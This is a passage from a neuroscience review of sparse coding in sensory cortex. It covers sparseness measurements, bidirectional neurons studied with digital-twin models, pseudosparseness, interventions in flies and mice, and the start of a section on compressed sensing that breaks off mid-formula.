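In calcium imaging, neurons produce a protein or carry a dye that glows more brightly when calcium enters the cell, as it does during spikes. A two-photon microscope can film hundreds of these cells at once. In *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used this method to record 1,225 neurons in one awake macaque and 982 in another. Each monkey saw 2,250 natural images three times, for one second each time.

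Tang and colleagues called a response strong if it exceeded half of that neuron's largest response to any image. On average, an image produced strong responses in 6.0 neurons in the first monkey (0.49%) and 4.1 in the second (0.42%). The average neuron responded strongly to 0.49% of the images in the first monkey and 0.41% in the second, which they describe as high lifetime sparseness accompanying high population sparseness. But the two percentages for each monkey have to agree, because both equal the total number of strong responses divided by the number of neurons times the number of images.

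The percentage also depends on how many images the experimenters show, because a larger set is more likely to include one that the neuron strongly prefers, which raises the threshold. A neuron whose responses follow an exponential distribution, for example, would respond "strongly" to about 9% of 100 images but only about 2% of 2,250. The neurons in Tang and colleagues' study were therefore only about four times as selective as this moderately sparse neuron, much less than the figure of 0.5% might suggest.

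Tang and colleagues then tested how much information the strong responses carry. They used a simple classifier to identify which of the 2,250 images the monkey had seen, based on the responses to a single presentation. Guessing would be right 0.04% of the time.

| Responses given to the classifier | First monkey | Second monkey |
|---|---|---|
| All | 54% correct | 38% correct |
| Strongest 0.5% only | 28% correct | 21% correct |

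Removing only the strongest 0.5% of responses also cut accuracy by about half. A few strong responses therefore carry a disproportionate amount of the information. Weaker responses also contribute, since the classifier came within 1% of its full accuracy only when it had the strongest 30–40% of responses.

Firing is also sparse in mouse V1. In *Natural images are reliably represented by sparse and variable populations of neurons*, Yoshida and Ohki (2020) found that 2.5% of recorded neurons responded to a typical natural image, although 85% responded to at least one of 200 images. Any two images shared only about 5% of their responsive cells. A moving grating activated 12.5% of the same population, five times as many neurons as a natural image.

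Yoshida and Ohki also reconstructed the images from the activity. A small number of highly responsive neurons was enough, and adding the others made the reconstruction slightly worse. This seems to contradict the result in monkeys, possibly because the task there was to pick the image out of 2,250 rather than rebuild it. Noise from weakly responding cells may harm one task more than the other.

### Smells, objects and people

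Odour responses also seem sparse. Cindy Poo and Jeffry Isaacson reported in 2009 that a typical odour excited only about a tenth of the cells they recorded in the rat's piriform cortex, the main cortical area for smell.

The inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, has neurons that respond to complex objects such as faces. The earlier recordings that *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reviews do not show these neurons firing more sparsely than those in V1, even though any particular object is rarer than an edge. Spike counts followed a roughly exponential distribution in both areas, and sparseness did not increase from V1 to V4, an area between the two.

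The best-known selective neurons are in the human medial temporal lobe, which is important for memory. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues described neurons in epilepsy patients that each responded to very different pictures of one person, such as the actress Jennifer Aniston. Each neuron probably also responds to things the researchers did not show, so these neurons are unlikely to form a local code, with one neuron per person. If each neuron responded to only one of the thousands of people and things a patient knows, researchers showing a hundred or so pictures would almost never find a neuron that responded to any of them.

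### Neurons that signal in both directions

The studies so far looked mainly for increases in firing. Nikos Karantzas and colleagues, in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026), also studied decreases. They found that many neurons in V1 and V4 fire steadily when the screen is grey, speed up for one visual feature and slow down for another.

A monkey cannot view enough photographs in an experiment to show which ones affect a neuron most. Karantzas and colleagues therefore built a "digital twin" of each neuron, a model that predicts the neuron's response to any image. They started from an artificial network trained to classify photographs, whose layers detect features such as edges and textures. For each neuron, they used its recorded responses to thousands of images to fit weights that turn those features into a predicted response. They kept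 a twin only if its predictions correlated above 0.4 with the neuron's average responses to images left out of the fitting. This left 443 of 453 neurons in V1 and 205 of 394 in V4.

Each twin then predicted responses to 1.2 million photographs. The researchers measured the skewness of these predictions:

skewness = mean of (r − mean r)³ / (standard deviation of r)³

Skewness is 0 if responses are spread symmetrically around the mean, and large if most are low and a few are very high. An exponential distribution has a skewness of 2, and Karantzas and colleagues called neurons with a lower skewness non-sparse.

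| Area | Neurons with reliable twins | Non-sparse | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 443 | 315 | 71% |
| V4 | 205 | 168 | 82% |

The values formed a continuum with no gap at 2, so the percentages depend on a cut-off chosen for convenience. Adding 10 spikes per second to every response lowers S but leaves skewness unchanged, so low skewness does not by itself show that a neuron has a high baseline. Karantzas and colleagues measured baselines separately, while the screen was grey, and found that neurons with higher baselines tended to have lower skewness.

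For each non-sparse neuron, the researchers selected the photographs with the highest and lowest predicted responses, after equalising overall contrast within the receptive field. They also used the twins to generate artificial images that maximised or minimised the predicted response. The images at both ends had consistent content. For V1 neurons, the images showed edges and stripes, and for V4 neurons, they showed more complex features such as curved contours, textures and combinations of colours.

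The researchers tested this impression with a model of how similar images look to people. In V1, the ten most activating photographs were significantly more alike than random ones for 293 of the 315 non-sparse neurons, and the least activating photographs were significantly more alike than random ones for 281. In V4, this was true of both sets for all 168 neurons.

The least activating image for a standard simple cell is already known to be its preferred stripes with light and dark swapped. The suppressive images for the recorded V1 neurons also differed from the preferred ones in orientation, spatial frequency and texture, and no general rule linked the two.

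### Checks on the digital twins

The most direct check used images that the monkeys had seen but that were not used to train the twins. For each non-sparse neuron, Karantzas and colleagues took the test image with the lowest predicted response. The recorded response to that image was usually below the neuron's baseline, as predicted. The check failed for sparse neurons, which already fire so little that there is almost nothing to suppress.

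The researchers also passed the selected images through a second set of models, which for V4 had a different architecture and learned from the recordings alone. The two sets agreed on which images were extreme, so the features are unlikely to be quirks of one network. However, both sets learned from the same recordings and could share any errors in them.

Skewness in the predictions correlated only moderately with skewness in the recordings (0.54 in V1 and 0.66 in V4), so the number of non-sparse neurons is less certain than their existence. The researchers also did not show the monkeys the images that the twins selected as most suppressive. Other studies have confirmed the most exciting images this way, but few have tested suppressive ones.

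Karantzas and colleagues found the same pattern in three visual areas of the mouse. Across the 1,074 neurons they recorded, the skewness of the predictions correlated with that of the recordings at about 0.8. They also cite independent recordings from macaque V4 in which neurons had both preferred and "anti-preferred" stimuli.

### Fewer neurons, more spikes

Karantzas and colleagues suggest that two-way signalling lets the brain represent the same number of features with fewer neurons. Two neurons that signal only increases could represent features A and B separately. One neuron with a raised baseline could speed up for A and slow down for B. The information it carries is

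I = H(r) − H(r|x)

where H(r) measures the variety of its responses and H(r|x) measures how much they vary when the stimulus x is the same. Using rates both above and below the baseline increases H(r). The gain is largest if A and B are both common and occur independently. It shrinks if a higher baseline also makes the response noisier.

The neuron's firing rate can also be ambiguous. If A and B appear together, their effects may cancel, and the neuron will fire as if neither were there. Other neurons would have to resolve the ambiguity, which may be possible because Karantzas and colleagues found that a feature that suppresses one neuron often excites another.

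A two-way neuron uses energy to fire steadily at a baseline rate. In Attwell and Laughlin's energy budget for rodents, a silent neuron and its glial cell use about as much energy as 0.6 spikes per second. Removing one neuron therefore saves only enough energy for a small rise in another's baseline. If two-way neurons are efficient, the scarce resource is more likely to be space or wiring than energy.

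Two-way neurons also fit poorly with the rule in *Convex Efficient Coding* for when to split a variable into two channels. The rule favours a pair of ON and OFF cells for a variable that is rarely at its lowest value, but a two-way neuron carries such a variable in a single channel. Karantzas and colleagues suggest that total activity might stay roughly constant because each image excites some neurons and suppresses others. This would limit energy use, but they did not test whether activity does stay constant.

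### The same busy neurons every time

A population can score high on sparseness even if the same few neurons are active for every stimulus. Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021), in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, call this pseudosparseness. They measure it by correlating the neurons' responses to one stimulus with their responses to another, then averaging over all pairs of stimuli. This average is 0 if different stimuli activate unrelated sets of neurons, and 1 if the pattern of activity is always the same.

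They calculated it for 12 sets of recordings from seven areas of macaque cortex, and it ranged from 0.59 to 0.98. It was 0.64 for 122 neurons in the inferotemporal cortex responding to 110 objects, and 0.78 for 66 neurons in V1 with both gratings and natural images. The neurons' average activity for gratings had a correlation of 0.99 with their average activity for natural images.

Lehky and colleagues traced the effect to differences in baseline activity. In a simulated population, the index was 0.74 when baselines varied and 0.33 when all neurons had the same baseline. A narrow set of stimuli also raised the index, because neurons whose preferred stimuli were missing stayed quiet.

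This is a serious problem for studies that infer sparse coding from the spread of activity across neurons. Lehky and colleagues' claim that a high index means the population carries little information is less clearly right. Suppose that four neurons respond to one stimulus with rates (0, 0, 3, 0) and to another with (0, 0, 0, 3). The correlation is −0.33. If the first neuron now fires at a steady 20, the responses become (20, 0, 3, 0) and (20, 0, 0, 3), and the correlation rises to 0.97. The stimuli are as easy to tell apart as before, because a later neuron can ignore the constant 20. The steady firing wastes energy and makes the population look sparse, but it need not hide the sparse changes in the other neurons.

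The problem therefore affects some measurements more than others. Vinje and Gallant's pooled kurtosis could partly reflect differences in baseline, but their S could not, because they calculated it for one neuron at a time. Hromádka and colleagues counted changes from each neuron's baseline, so these differences don't affect their figure of 5% either. But baselines varied widely among their neurons, so the raw firing rates would probably have a high pseudosparseness index.

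### A thousand dimensions

The strongest version of efficient coding predicts that neurons remove all redundancy, so their responses are uncorrelated. In *Recordings of 10,000 neurons in visual cortex*, Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2018) released data for testing this on a large scale. They imaged about 10,000 neurons at once in mouse V1 while showing the mice 2,800 natural images.

*High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019) measured how much the responses varied along each principal component. Random fluctuations also create variation, so the researchers showed each image at least twice and counted only the variation that recurred. The variance of the nth component was proportional to 1/n.

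Under this rule, the first ten of 1,000 components account for 39% of the variance and the first hundred for 69%. The first ten would account for only 1% if the responses were uncorrelated and equally strong, and for all of it if the code had only ten dimensions. The mouse code lies between these extremes, since it uses many dimensions but keeps more redundancy than a code designed only to remove redundancy.

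The pattern in V1 persisted when the researchers whitened the images, so it does not simply come from the balance of coarse and fine detail in photographs. Their mathematical explanation was that if the variance fell more slowly, tiny changes in an image could cause large changes in the response. Some redundancy may therefore make the code more robust.

The exact rate of decline is less certain. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports a similar decline in macaques, but from only 166 neurons. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* reanalysed the mouse data with improved statistical methods and found that the later components decline faster than 1/n. The number of dimensions also depends on the stimuli. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* reports about 1,000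 dimensions for the 2,800 images but only about 30 for a set of 32.

These results are evidence against complete decorrelation but provide little evidence about sparseness, because rotating a code leaves the variance of every principal component unchanged. A code in which each neuron responds to a single image can therefore have the same variances as one in which every neuron responds to every image.

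### Why the measurements differ

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as active.

| Study | Neurons | Definition of an active neuron | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hromádka and colleagues | Rat auditory cortex | Over 20 spikes per second above baseline in 50 milliseconds | Under 5% |
| Yoshida and Ohki | Mouse V1 | Significant response that brightens the cell by over 10% | 2.5% |
| Tang and colleagues | Macaque V1, upper layer | Over half of the cell's own largest response | About 0.5% |

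These percentages don't show that monkeys have a sparser code than rats. Two measures can give different impressions even within one study. The neurons in Yoshida and Ohki's study had a sparseness index of only 0.36, on a scale like that of S. The index would have been about 0.98 if 2.5% of the neurons had responded equally and the rest had been silent. Many neurons without a significant response evidently still had some measured activity, though part of it may have been noise.

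Sachdev and colleagues add that researchers who study touch often use "sparse" to mean a low average firing rate, which may be unrelated to the stimulus.

The recording method also matters, because metal electrodes are more likely to detect active neurons. If an electrode's chance of detecting a neuron were proportional to the neuron's firing rate, the most active 16% of the neurons in Hromádka and colleagues' data would make up half of the sample. Karantzas and colleagues used electrodes of this general kind, so they probably overestimated the share of neurons with raised baselines.

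Calcium imaging has the opposite bias. Tang and colleagues' indicator responded reliably only between about 10 and 150 spikes per second, so it could miss isolated spikes and would miss a neuron slowing from 6 spikes per second to 2. The researchers identified cells by looking for places that brightened during an image, so a cell that only slowed down would not have appeared in the data. They also measured brightness relative to the moments before each image, which removed steady differences in baseline. Their method could hardly have detected the two-way neurons that Karantzas and colleagues describe. But imaging also leaves out completely unresponsive cells, which makes a population look less sparse than it is.

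The cells also came from different depths. Tang and colleagues imaged a thin upper layer of V1. In *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1*, Ito, Joana and colleagues (2022) recorded 217 macaque neurons across all layers. They compared responses to flashed images with responses during free viewing, when the monkeys could move their eyes. Free viewing increased lifetime sparseness significantly only in the upper layers. It also increased the share of neurons that responded from 53% to 86%. More V1 neurons can therefore respond even as those in the upper layers become more selective.

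The studies also differ in whether the animals were anaesthetised. Lehky and colleagues' V1 and V2 data came from anaesthetised monkeys, and Yoshida and Ohki used anaesthetised mice for their main results. Anaesthesia can change how selective neurons are as well as how much they fire. *Awake perception is associated with dedicated neuronal assemblies in the cerebral cortex* reports that many auditory neurons that responded to only a few sounds in awake mice fell silent or became less specific under isoflurane.

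Vinje and Gallant showed that small stimuli make V1 activity look denser. The choice of stimuli can change the share of active neurons severalfold.

### Inferring an objective from firing

Even perfect recordings would not show why neurons fire sparsely. Spike counts in V1 and inferotemporal cortex are roughly exponentially distributed, which is consistent with neurons carrying as much information as possible on a limited energy supply, because an exponential distribution has the highest possible entropy for a given average rate. But a neuron that adds up many varied inputs and fires only above a threshold can produce a similar distribution even if it isn't optimised to carry information.

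A more demanding test is whether natural stimuli activate fewer neurons than artificial stimuli of similar richness, as they should if evolution or learning has adapted the code to the natural world. The evidence is mixed. Natural images activated far fewer mouse neurons than gratings did, but Vinje and Gallant found no difference in monkeys. In the rat auditory cortex, natural sounds produced slightly weaker responses than sweeps. Differences in contrast or loudness could also explain results like these, since a grating fills the receptive field with strong edges, unlike most patches of a photograph.

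Recordings can rule out some objectives. Neurons with raised baselines are hard to reconcile with a code that minimises spikes alone, and the 1/n rule is hard to reconcile with one that only removes redundancy. Objectives that balance several penalties are much harder to exclude, because many different balances predict similar activity under normal conditions. Their predictions differ when conditions change, for example when energy becomes scarce or inhibition weakens.

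## Experiments that change how sparsely neurons fire

Fruit flies have more trouble learning to tell two odours apart when the odours activate overlapping sets of neurons in the part of the brain that stores odour memories. This correlation fits the argument that sparse codes help learning by reducing overlap. But similar odours also activate similar receptors in the fly's antennae, so flies might confuse them whatever the later neurons do. To find out whether the overlap itself matters, researchers have to change the activity of the later neurons without changing the odours or receptors.

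Experiments that change how sparsely neurons fire can test whether sparse firing is useful to an animal, saves energy, or results from learning. The best evidence about usefulness comes from flies. Experiments on underfed mice provide evidence about energy, and recordings from growing ferrets provide evidence about learning.

### A denser odour code in fruit flies

Lin, Bygrave and colleagues (2014), in *Sparse, Decorrelated Odor Coding in the Mushroom Body Enhances Learned Odor Discrimination*, studied the mushroom body, where flies store memories of odours. Many of the projection neurons that bring it odour signals respond to most odours. The mushroom body itself has about 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells, but only 5–10% of them respond to any given odour, with just a few spikes each.

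Each side of the brain also has a single inhibitory neuron called APL, which forms a feedback loop with the Kenyon cells. When Lin and colleagues activated the Kenyon cells, APL responded, and when they blocked the Kenyon cells' output, APL stopped responding to odours. Activating APL almost abolished the Kenyon cells' responses, while blocking its output greatly increased them. A later paper, *Localized inhibition in the Drosophila mushroom body*, reports that APL inhibits nearby Kenyon cells more than distant ones. Another, *The anterior paired lateral neuron normalizes odour-evoked activity* (Prisco, Deimel and colleagues, 2021), examines APL's effect in the region where the projection neurons' signals arrive.

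A small example shows why this inhibition should matter most for similar odours. Suppose three Kenyon cells receive inputs of (6, 4, 1) from one odour, (4, 6, 1) from a similar odour and (0, 1, 6) from a different one. If inhibition subtracts 5 from each input and rates cannot fall below zero, the responses are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). No two odours share an active cell, so a memory of one does not affect the others. Without the inhibition, a later neuron that learned connections matching the first odour's pattern would respond to the similar odour 92% as strongly as to the first, but to the different odour only 19% as strongly.

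To test this in flies, Lin and colleagues used a gene that blocks a neuron's output when the fly is warmer than about 30 °C. They switched the gene on at random in neither, one or both of each fly's APL neurons, so experimental and control flies had the same genetic make-up. They tested 694 flies in individual chambers, then dissected each one to see which neurons had been blocked.

The similar odours were two mixtures of the same chemicals, in proportions of 4:1 and 1:4. The dissimilar pair was the 4:1 mixture and an unrelated chemical, δ-decalactone. Each fly received electric shocks while smelling the 4:1 mixture. Five minutes later, the fly could move between that odour and the other one, and the researchers measured how much its preference had changed. They imaged Kenyon cells in other flies and calculated population sparseness with the formula S that Vinje and Gallant used.

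| Effect of blocking APL | Similar odours | Dissimilar odours |
|---|---|---|
| Population sparseness | Fell for both | Fell for the mixture only |
| Correlation between the two responses | Rose | Did not change |
| Learned discrimination | Worse | Normal |

At 21 °C, when the block was off, flies with the gene in both APL neurons did as well as the controls on both pairs.

Normal performance on dissimilar odours makes a general learning problem unlikely. It also shows that a loss of sparseness is not harmful in itself, because the Kenyon cells' response to the odour paired with shock became less sparse in both tasks. Performance suffered only when the responses to the two odours also became more alike. This is good evidence for Földiák's argument about overlap, which does not concern energy use.

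Blocking APL made the Kenyon cells' responses stronger as well as more widespread, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two effects. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that APL might influence discrimination in a way unrelated to sparseness, though they consider this less plausible.

More inhibition doesn't always improve learning. Earlier studies found that reducing APL's production of its transmitter, GABA, could improve learning. Lin and colleagues repeated this milder treatment and found that it slightly increased Kenyon cell activity but left sparseness unchanged. They suggest that stronger responses help a fly recall a memory as long as the patterns stay distinct. *Functional architecture of reward learning in mushroom body extrinsic neurons* reports that in fly larvae, both strongly reducing and strongly driving APL impaired learning about a single odour. An extremely sparse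 code would also be unreliable. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* points out that if only one Kenyon cell responded to an odour, the fly would miss the odour whenever that cell failed to fire.

### Underfed mice save energy without firing less

If the brain saves energy mainly by limiting spikes, a shortage of food should make neurons fire less. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity* by feeding male mice less for two to three weeks, until they had lost 15% of their body weight. The mice ate their fill before the recordings, so immediate hunger doesn't explain the results.

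While the mice watched a film of natural scenes, the excitatory current entering neurons in the upper layers of V1 was 29% lower than in well-fed mice. Those neurons therefore needed about 29% less ATP to pump the incoming ions back out. Their firing rate and the estimated energy they used for spikes did not change. A fluorescent sensor confirmed that the visual cortex used ATP more slowly.

The energy saving came from AMPA receptors, the channels that let in most of the excitatory current when glutamate arrives. In slices of visual cortex, a single channel conducted 37% less current in underfed mice, although about the same number of channels opened.

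Two other changes kept the neurons firing. The cell's electrical resistance rose by 22%, so a given current changed the voltage more. With the current at 0.71 of normal, the expected voltage response was 0.71 × 1.22 = 0.87 of normal, and the measured response was 0.83. The resting voltage also moved 6–7 millivolts closer to the firing threshold, which compensated for the remaining reduction. Padamsey and colleagues estimated that the two changes together did not significantly alter the energy a neuron used at rest.

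These adjustments made the neurons less precise. Random voltage fluctuations became larger relative to the distance to the spike threshold, so weak inputs, such as stripes at the wrong orientation for the cell, triggered spikes more often. Strong inputs triggered fewer spikes, and the total number of spikes stayed the same, but the neurons' orientation tuning became 32% broader.

The loss affected only fine distinctions. A decoder using the activity of V1 neurons could tell outdoor scenes from scenes inside a cage equally well in both groups of mice, but in underfed mice it was worse at telling apart scenes from the same place. In a swimming task, mice had to find a platform by choosing between two striped patterns. Underfed mice did as well as the others when the stripes' orientations differed by 10 degrees, but worse at 7.5 degrees. At 5 degrees, the two groups did not differ significantly.

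Underfed mice had low levels of leptin, a hormone that fat cells release. Giving them leptin for ten days restored both the tuning and the decoder's accuracy even though their food was still restricted, so the neurons were not simply short of energy. The cortex seems to adjust its energy use in response to a signal about the body's reserves.

This is good evidence that precision uses energy, but it does not show that a shortage of energy makes activity sparser. With broader tuning, each neuron responds to more orientations, so activity probably became slightly less sparse. Selective firing may even use a lot of energy, because a neuron needs strong synaptic currents to keep its responses well above the noise.

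Synapses are an attractive target for saving energy because they use so much of it. Padamsey and colleagues cite an estimate that excitatory synaptic currents account for 57% of the energy grey matter uses for electrical signalling. If all those currents fell by 29%, signalling would use about 17% less energy with no fewer spikes. This agrees with *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, whose simulated networks saved the most energy by reducing the input to each unit. *Shared input and recurrency in neural networks for metabolically efficient information transmission* describes a model of a cortical area that saves energy by weakening its synapses but transmits less information as a result.

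The experiment leaves open whether the need to save energy kept firing rates low over evolution. V1 neurons may already fire as little as they can while remaining useful, in which case it would be easier to save energy at synapses. *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, a follow-up, indicates in its title that the cortex's response to food restriction depends on sex.

Padamsey and colleagues cite experiments in which underfed fruit flies shut down the pathways for long-term memory. When researchers reactivated those pathways, the flies formed memories again but survived less well. This shows a trade-off between information and survival more directly than anything yet found in mammals, though it too concerns energy rather than sparseness.

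### Sparseness and visual experience

Sparse coding models learn their dictionaries from natural images, so one might expect a cortex that works the same way to fire more sparsely as a young animal gains visual experience. Berkes, White and Fiser (2009), in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, first checked this expectation in a model and found that three measures of sparseness all rose as it learned from photographs.

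They then analysed recordings from V1 in 15 ferrets watching a film. The youngest had just opened their eyes, at about 29 days, and the oldest were adults of 151 days. All three measures fell with age, with rank correlations of −0.65 for lifetime sparseness and −0.75 for population sparseness. The neurons also became more dependent on one another, whereas a code that removes redundancy should make them less dependent.

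Each electrode recorded several neurons at once, which makes activity look less sparse than it is. Berkes and colleagues argue that this does not affect comparisons between ages, which is reasonable if the electrodes recorded a similar number of neurons at every age.

Growing up changes much more than visual experience, so Berkes and colleagues also used anaesthesia to change cortical activity directly. In a sparse coding model, competition between units keeps many of them silent. When the researchers weakened the connections through which units compete in their model, its activity became less sparse.

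Researchers expected the anaesthetic isoflurane to make activity in V1 less sparse, because they reasoned that it disrupts connections within the cortex more than it disrupts the visual input. In three rats, it made activity more sparse.

The anaesthesia result is difficult to interpret. Isoflurane also lowered the firing rate, and if a neuron loses its weakest responses first, its activity becomes sparser without any change in competition. Such anaesthetics can also strengthen inhibition. The ferret results are a more direct challenge because they come from awake animals during the period when their visual cortex is adapting to what they see.

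Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013) replied in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* that a sparse coding model can also become less sparse as it learns. They used SAILnet, whose units adjust their thresholds until they reach a target firing rate. When the network began with high thresholds and strong inhibition, its units fired less than the target, so sparseness fell as the thresholds came down. Sparseness rose when the network began with lower thresholds and weaker inhibition. Both versions ended with similar sparseness, and their receptive fields matched those of macaque neurons equally well.

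Olshausen and Field's model can behave in the same way. If its dictionary patterns start out short, its activity is very sparse at first and becomes less sparse as the patterns grow. For example, with an image patch of (2, 0) and an L1 penalty of 0.2 per unit of activity, the pattern (1, 0) has a match of 2, so its unit responds strongly. The shorter pattern (0.1, 0) has a match of only 0.2, which the penalty cancels, so its unit stays silent.

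The reply shows that falling sparseness during development does not rule out a sparse code in the adult cortex, because the change depends on the starting point as well as the goal. But a model that fits either a rise or a fall in sparseness gains no support from either. The explanation would be more convincing if researchers found that thresholds or inhibition in young ferrets start above their adult levels.

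The reply does not explain the other findings. SAILnet's inhibition reduces correlations between units, but the ferrets' neurons became more interdependent. Zylberberg and DeWeese acknowledge that this counts against the idea that V1 removes redundancy, and that differences between awake and anaesthetised animals may be another problem.

Spontaneous activity in the mouse visual cortex becomes sparser during development, but this does not have to come from learning about images. In *Adaptation of spontaneous activity in the developing visual cortex*, Wosniack, Kirchner and colleagues (2021) modelled bursts of activity that occur before the eyes open and involve nearly all neurons. In the model, a burst is weaker if the cortex has recently been very active, and this adaptation gradually makes spontaneous activity sparser. They found signs of the same adaptation in recordings from mice.

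A better test of learning is to change what a young animal sees. Berkes and colleagues cite work by Hsu and Dayan in which a sparse coding model could predict changes in the receptive fields of kittens raised wearing goggles. This supports the idea that V1 learns from the statistics of its input, but models with objectives other than sparseness also learn from those statistics.

### Activating a few neurons in the cortex

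The most precise interventions in mammals use light. Researchers give neurons a light-sensitive channel, then activate selected cells with a laser while using calcium imaging to record how those cells and their neighbours respond.

In *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020) trained mice to lick for sugar water when they detected stimulation of neurons in the barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers. The mice could detect the activation of about 14 neurons, and their performance levelled off at about 37. Later parts of the brain can therefore act on signals from very few cortical neurons, as they would need to if the cortex used a sparse code.

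The result doesn't show that mice normally rely on so few neurons. Dalgleish and colleagues chose cells that carried the light-sensitive channel, regardless of what those cells normally responded to. The mice also had a strong incentive to learn the artificial signal, and they needed fewer neurons as they learned. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks* describes a similar effect in monkeys that learned to detect electrical stimulation of the visual cortex. Over a few thousand trials, the current they needed fell from about 50 microamps to 5.

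In *A latent pool of neurons silenced by sensory-evoked inhibition can be recruited*, Gauld, Packer and colleagues (2024) tested how stimulation affects the perception of a real touch. Mice felt whisker movements on both sides and licked to report which movement was larger. About 72% of the recorded neurons showed no significant preference for either side. The researchers call these "non-coding", though the neurons might represent something the task did not test.

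When the two movements were hard to tell apart, Gauld and colleagues used light to try to activate 30 neurons at once, and about 19 responded. On average, this did not change the mice's choices. But the more neurons responded, the more often the mice reported a larger movement on the opposite side of the body, which sends that part of the cortex most of its touch signals. The correlation was 0.3, so the number of neurons activated accounted for only about 9% of the variation in this bias.

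Most of the activated neurons were non-coding, and the number of these non-coding neurons predicted the bias. The number of activated neurons that preferred one side did not predict it, but there were few of these, so the experiment had little power to detect their influence.

The light had less effect on non-coding neurons when the whiskers moved at the same time. Touch evidently triggers inhibition that helps keep these neurons silent. The light partly overcame that inhibition but did not remove it, so this experiment is not the mammalian equivalent of blocking APL.

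The experiment also did not show that a denser code improves perception, because a mouse that reports the opposite side more often is more biased but not necessarily more accurate. Gauld and colleagues note that recent work in the visual cortex suggests stimulating non-coding neurons can impair performance. That would be consistent with inhibition protecting a sparse signal from irrelevant activity, but extra activity could also interfere with a dense code.

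### The missing test in mammals

None of these mammalian experiments varied sparseness while keeping the total amount of firing constant and then measured how well the animals could tell stimuli apart. Lin and colleagues described a decisive version of this experiment for flies, in which researchers would create memories by activating arbitrary sets of Kenyon cells, varying both the size of the sets and their overlap. In 2014 they considered this technically impossible.

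Light stimulation may now make a similar experiment possible in mice, since Dalgleish and colleagues could target up to 200 chosen neurons. Some mice could learn to distinguish two random sets of 10 neurons from those 200, and others two random sets of 100. The small sets would share 0.5 neurons on average, or 5% of each set, while the large ones would share 50, or half. Making each neuron in a small set fire ten times as many spikes would keep the total the same. If low overlap helps mice learn, they should learn to distinguish the small sets more easily. Varying the overlap independently of set size would show whether size matters too.

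The patterns evoked by stimulation could also resemble natural ones. *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* stimulated groups of V1 neurons that preferred the same orientation. A decoder trained only on responses to real stripes could classify the resulting activity.

The main difficulty is that other neurons in the cortex react to the stimulation. In Gauld and colleagues' experiment, stimulation during touch suppressed an average of 20 other neurons and activated 12 or 13, and it reduced the touch responses of untargeted neurons by about 19%. *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex* reports the opposite effect in V1 of mice at rest, where activating one neuron excited many others. *A real-time all-optical interface for dynamic perturbation of neural activity during behavior* notes that the effects of stimulation can also fade over repeated trials or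 reverse with the animal's behavioural state. The number of neurons stimulated does not determine how many become active, so researchers would have to measure sparseness across the whole local population during the task.

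## Theorems on recovering sparse signals

The third step in the case for sparse codes is that a few measurements are enough to recover a sparse signal, so a narrow channel can carry it. The evidence is mathematical and comes from compressed sensing, a theory that Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg, Terence Tao and David Donoho developed in the mid-2000s. The theory specifies how many measurements recovery requires and which kinds work.

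The starting point is a system of linear equations,

y = Φz

Here z is a list of N unknown values, at most K of which are nonzero. Φ is a table with M rows and N columns, and y is the list of M measurements. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the unknowns, and each column of Φ is the pattern that one unknown produces across the measurements. We first assume that the receiver knows Φ.

If M is smaller than N, infinitely many lists z fit the same y. Knowing that z is sparse can remove the ambiguity. Two signals with K non-zero entries each differ in at most 2K places. They therefore always produce different measurements if every set of 2K columns of Φ is linearly independent, meaning that no column in the set is a weighted sum of the others. The spark of Φ is the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent. *On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations*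 (2010) restates a theorem that a solution with fewer non-zero entries than half the spark is the unique sparsest one. Almost every table with 40 rows has a spark of 41, so in principle 40 exact measurements determine any signal with 20 non-zero entries.

Finding that signal is much harder. With N = 10,000 and K = 20, there are about 4 × 10⁶¹ possible sets of non-zero entries to check. *Thresholds for the Recovery of Sparse Solutions via L1 Minimization* (Donoho and Tanner, 2006) describes two alternatives to checking them all. Least squares is quick but typically makes every entry non-zero. Linear programming, a standard and efficient kind of optimisation, can find the sparsest solution of many systems by minimising the L1 norm, the sum of the entries' absolute values.

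### Why the L1 norm finds the sparse solution

Take two measurements of three unknowns, with columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the true signal is (0, 0, 5), the measurements are (3, 4). Every solution has the form

z = (3 − 0.6t, 4 − 0.8t, t)

for some number t. Three of these solutions are:

| t | Solution | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 4, 0) | 7 | 25 |
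| 2.5 | (1.5, 2, 2.5) | 6 | 12.5 |
| 5 | (0, 0, 5) | 5 | 25 |

The sum of squares is lowest at t = 2.5, where all three entries are non-zero. Squaring penalises large entries heavily, so least squares spreads the signal across several entries. The L1 norm is 7 − 0.4t between t = 0 and t = 5, and 2.4t − 7 beyond that, so it is lowest at t = 5. Its graph consists of straight lines that meet where an entry passes through zero, and its lowest point is at one of these corners, so minimising the L1 norm tends to produce zeros.

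If the true signal were (3, 4, 0), the measurements would be the same, so the method would still return (0, 0, 5), which would be wrong. Two measurements are too few here for signals with two non-zero entries.

### Conditions on the measurements

The columns of Φ must not be too alike. If each column has length 1, the coherence μ is the largest absolute inner product between two of them (the sum of the products of their matching entries). Minimising the L1 norm recovers every signal with

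K < ½(1 + 1/μ)

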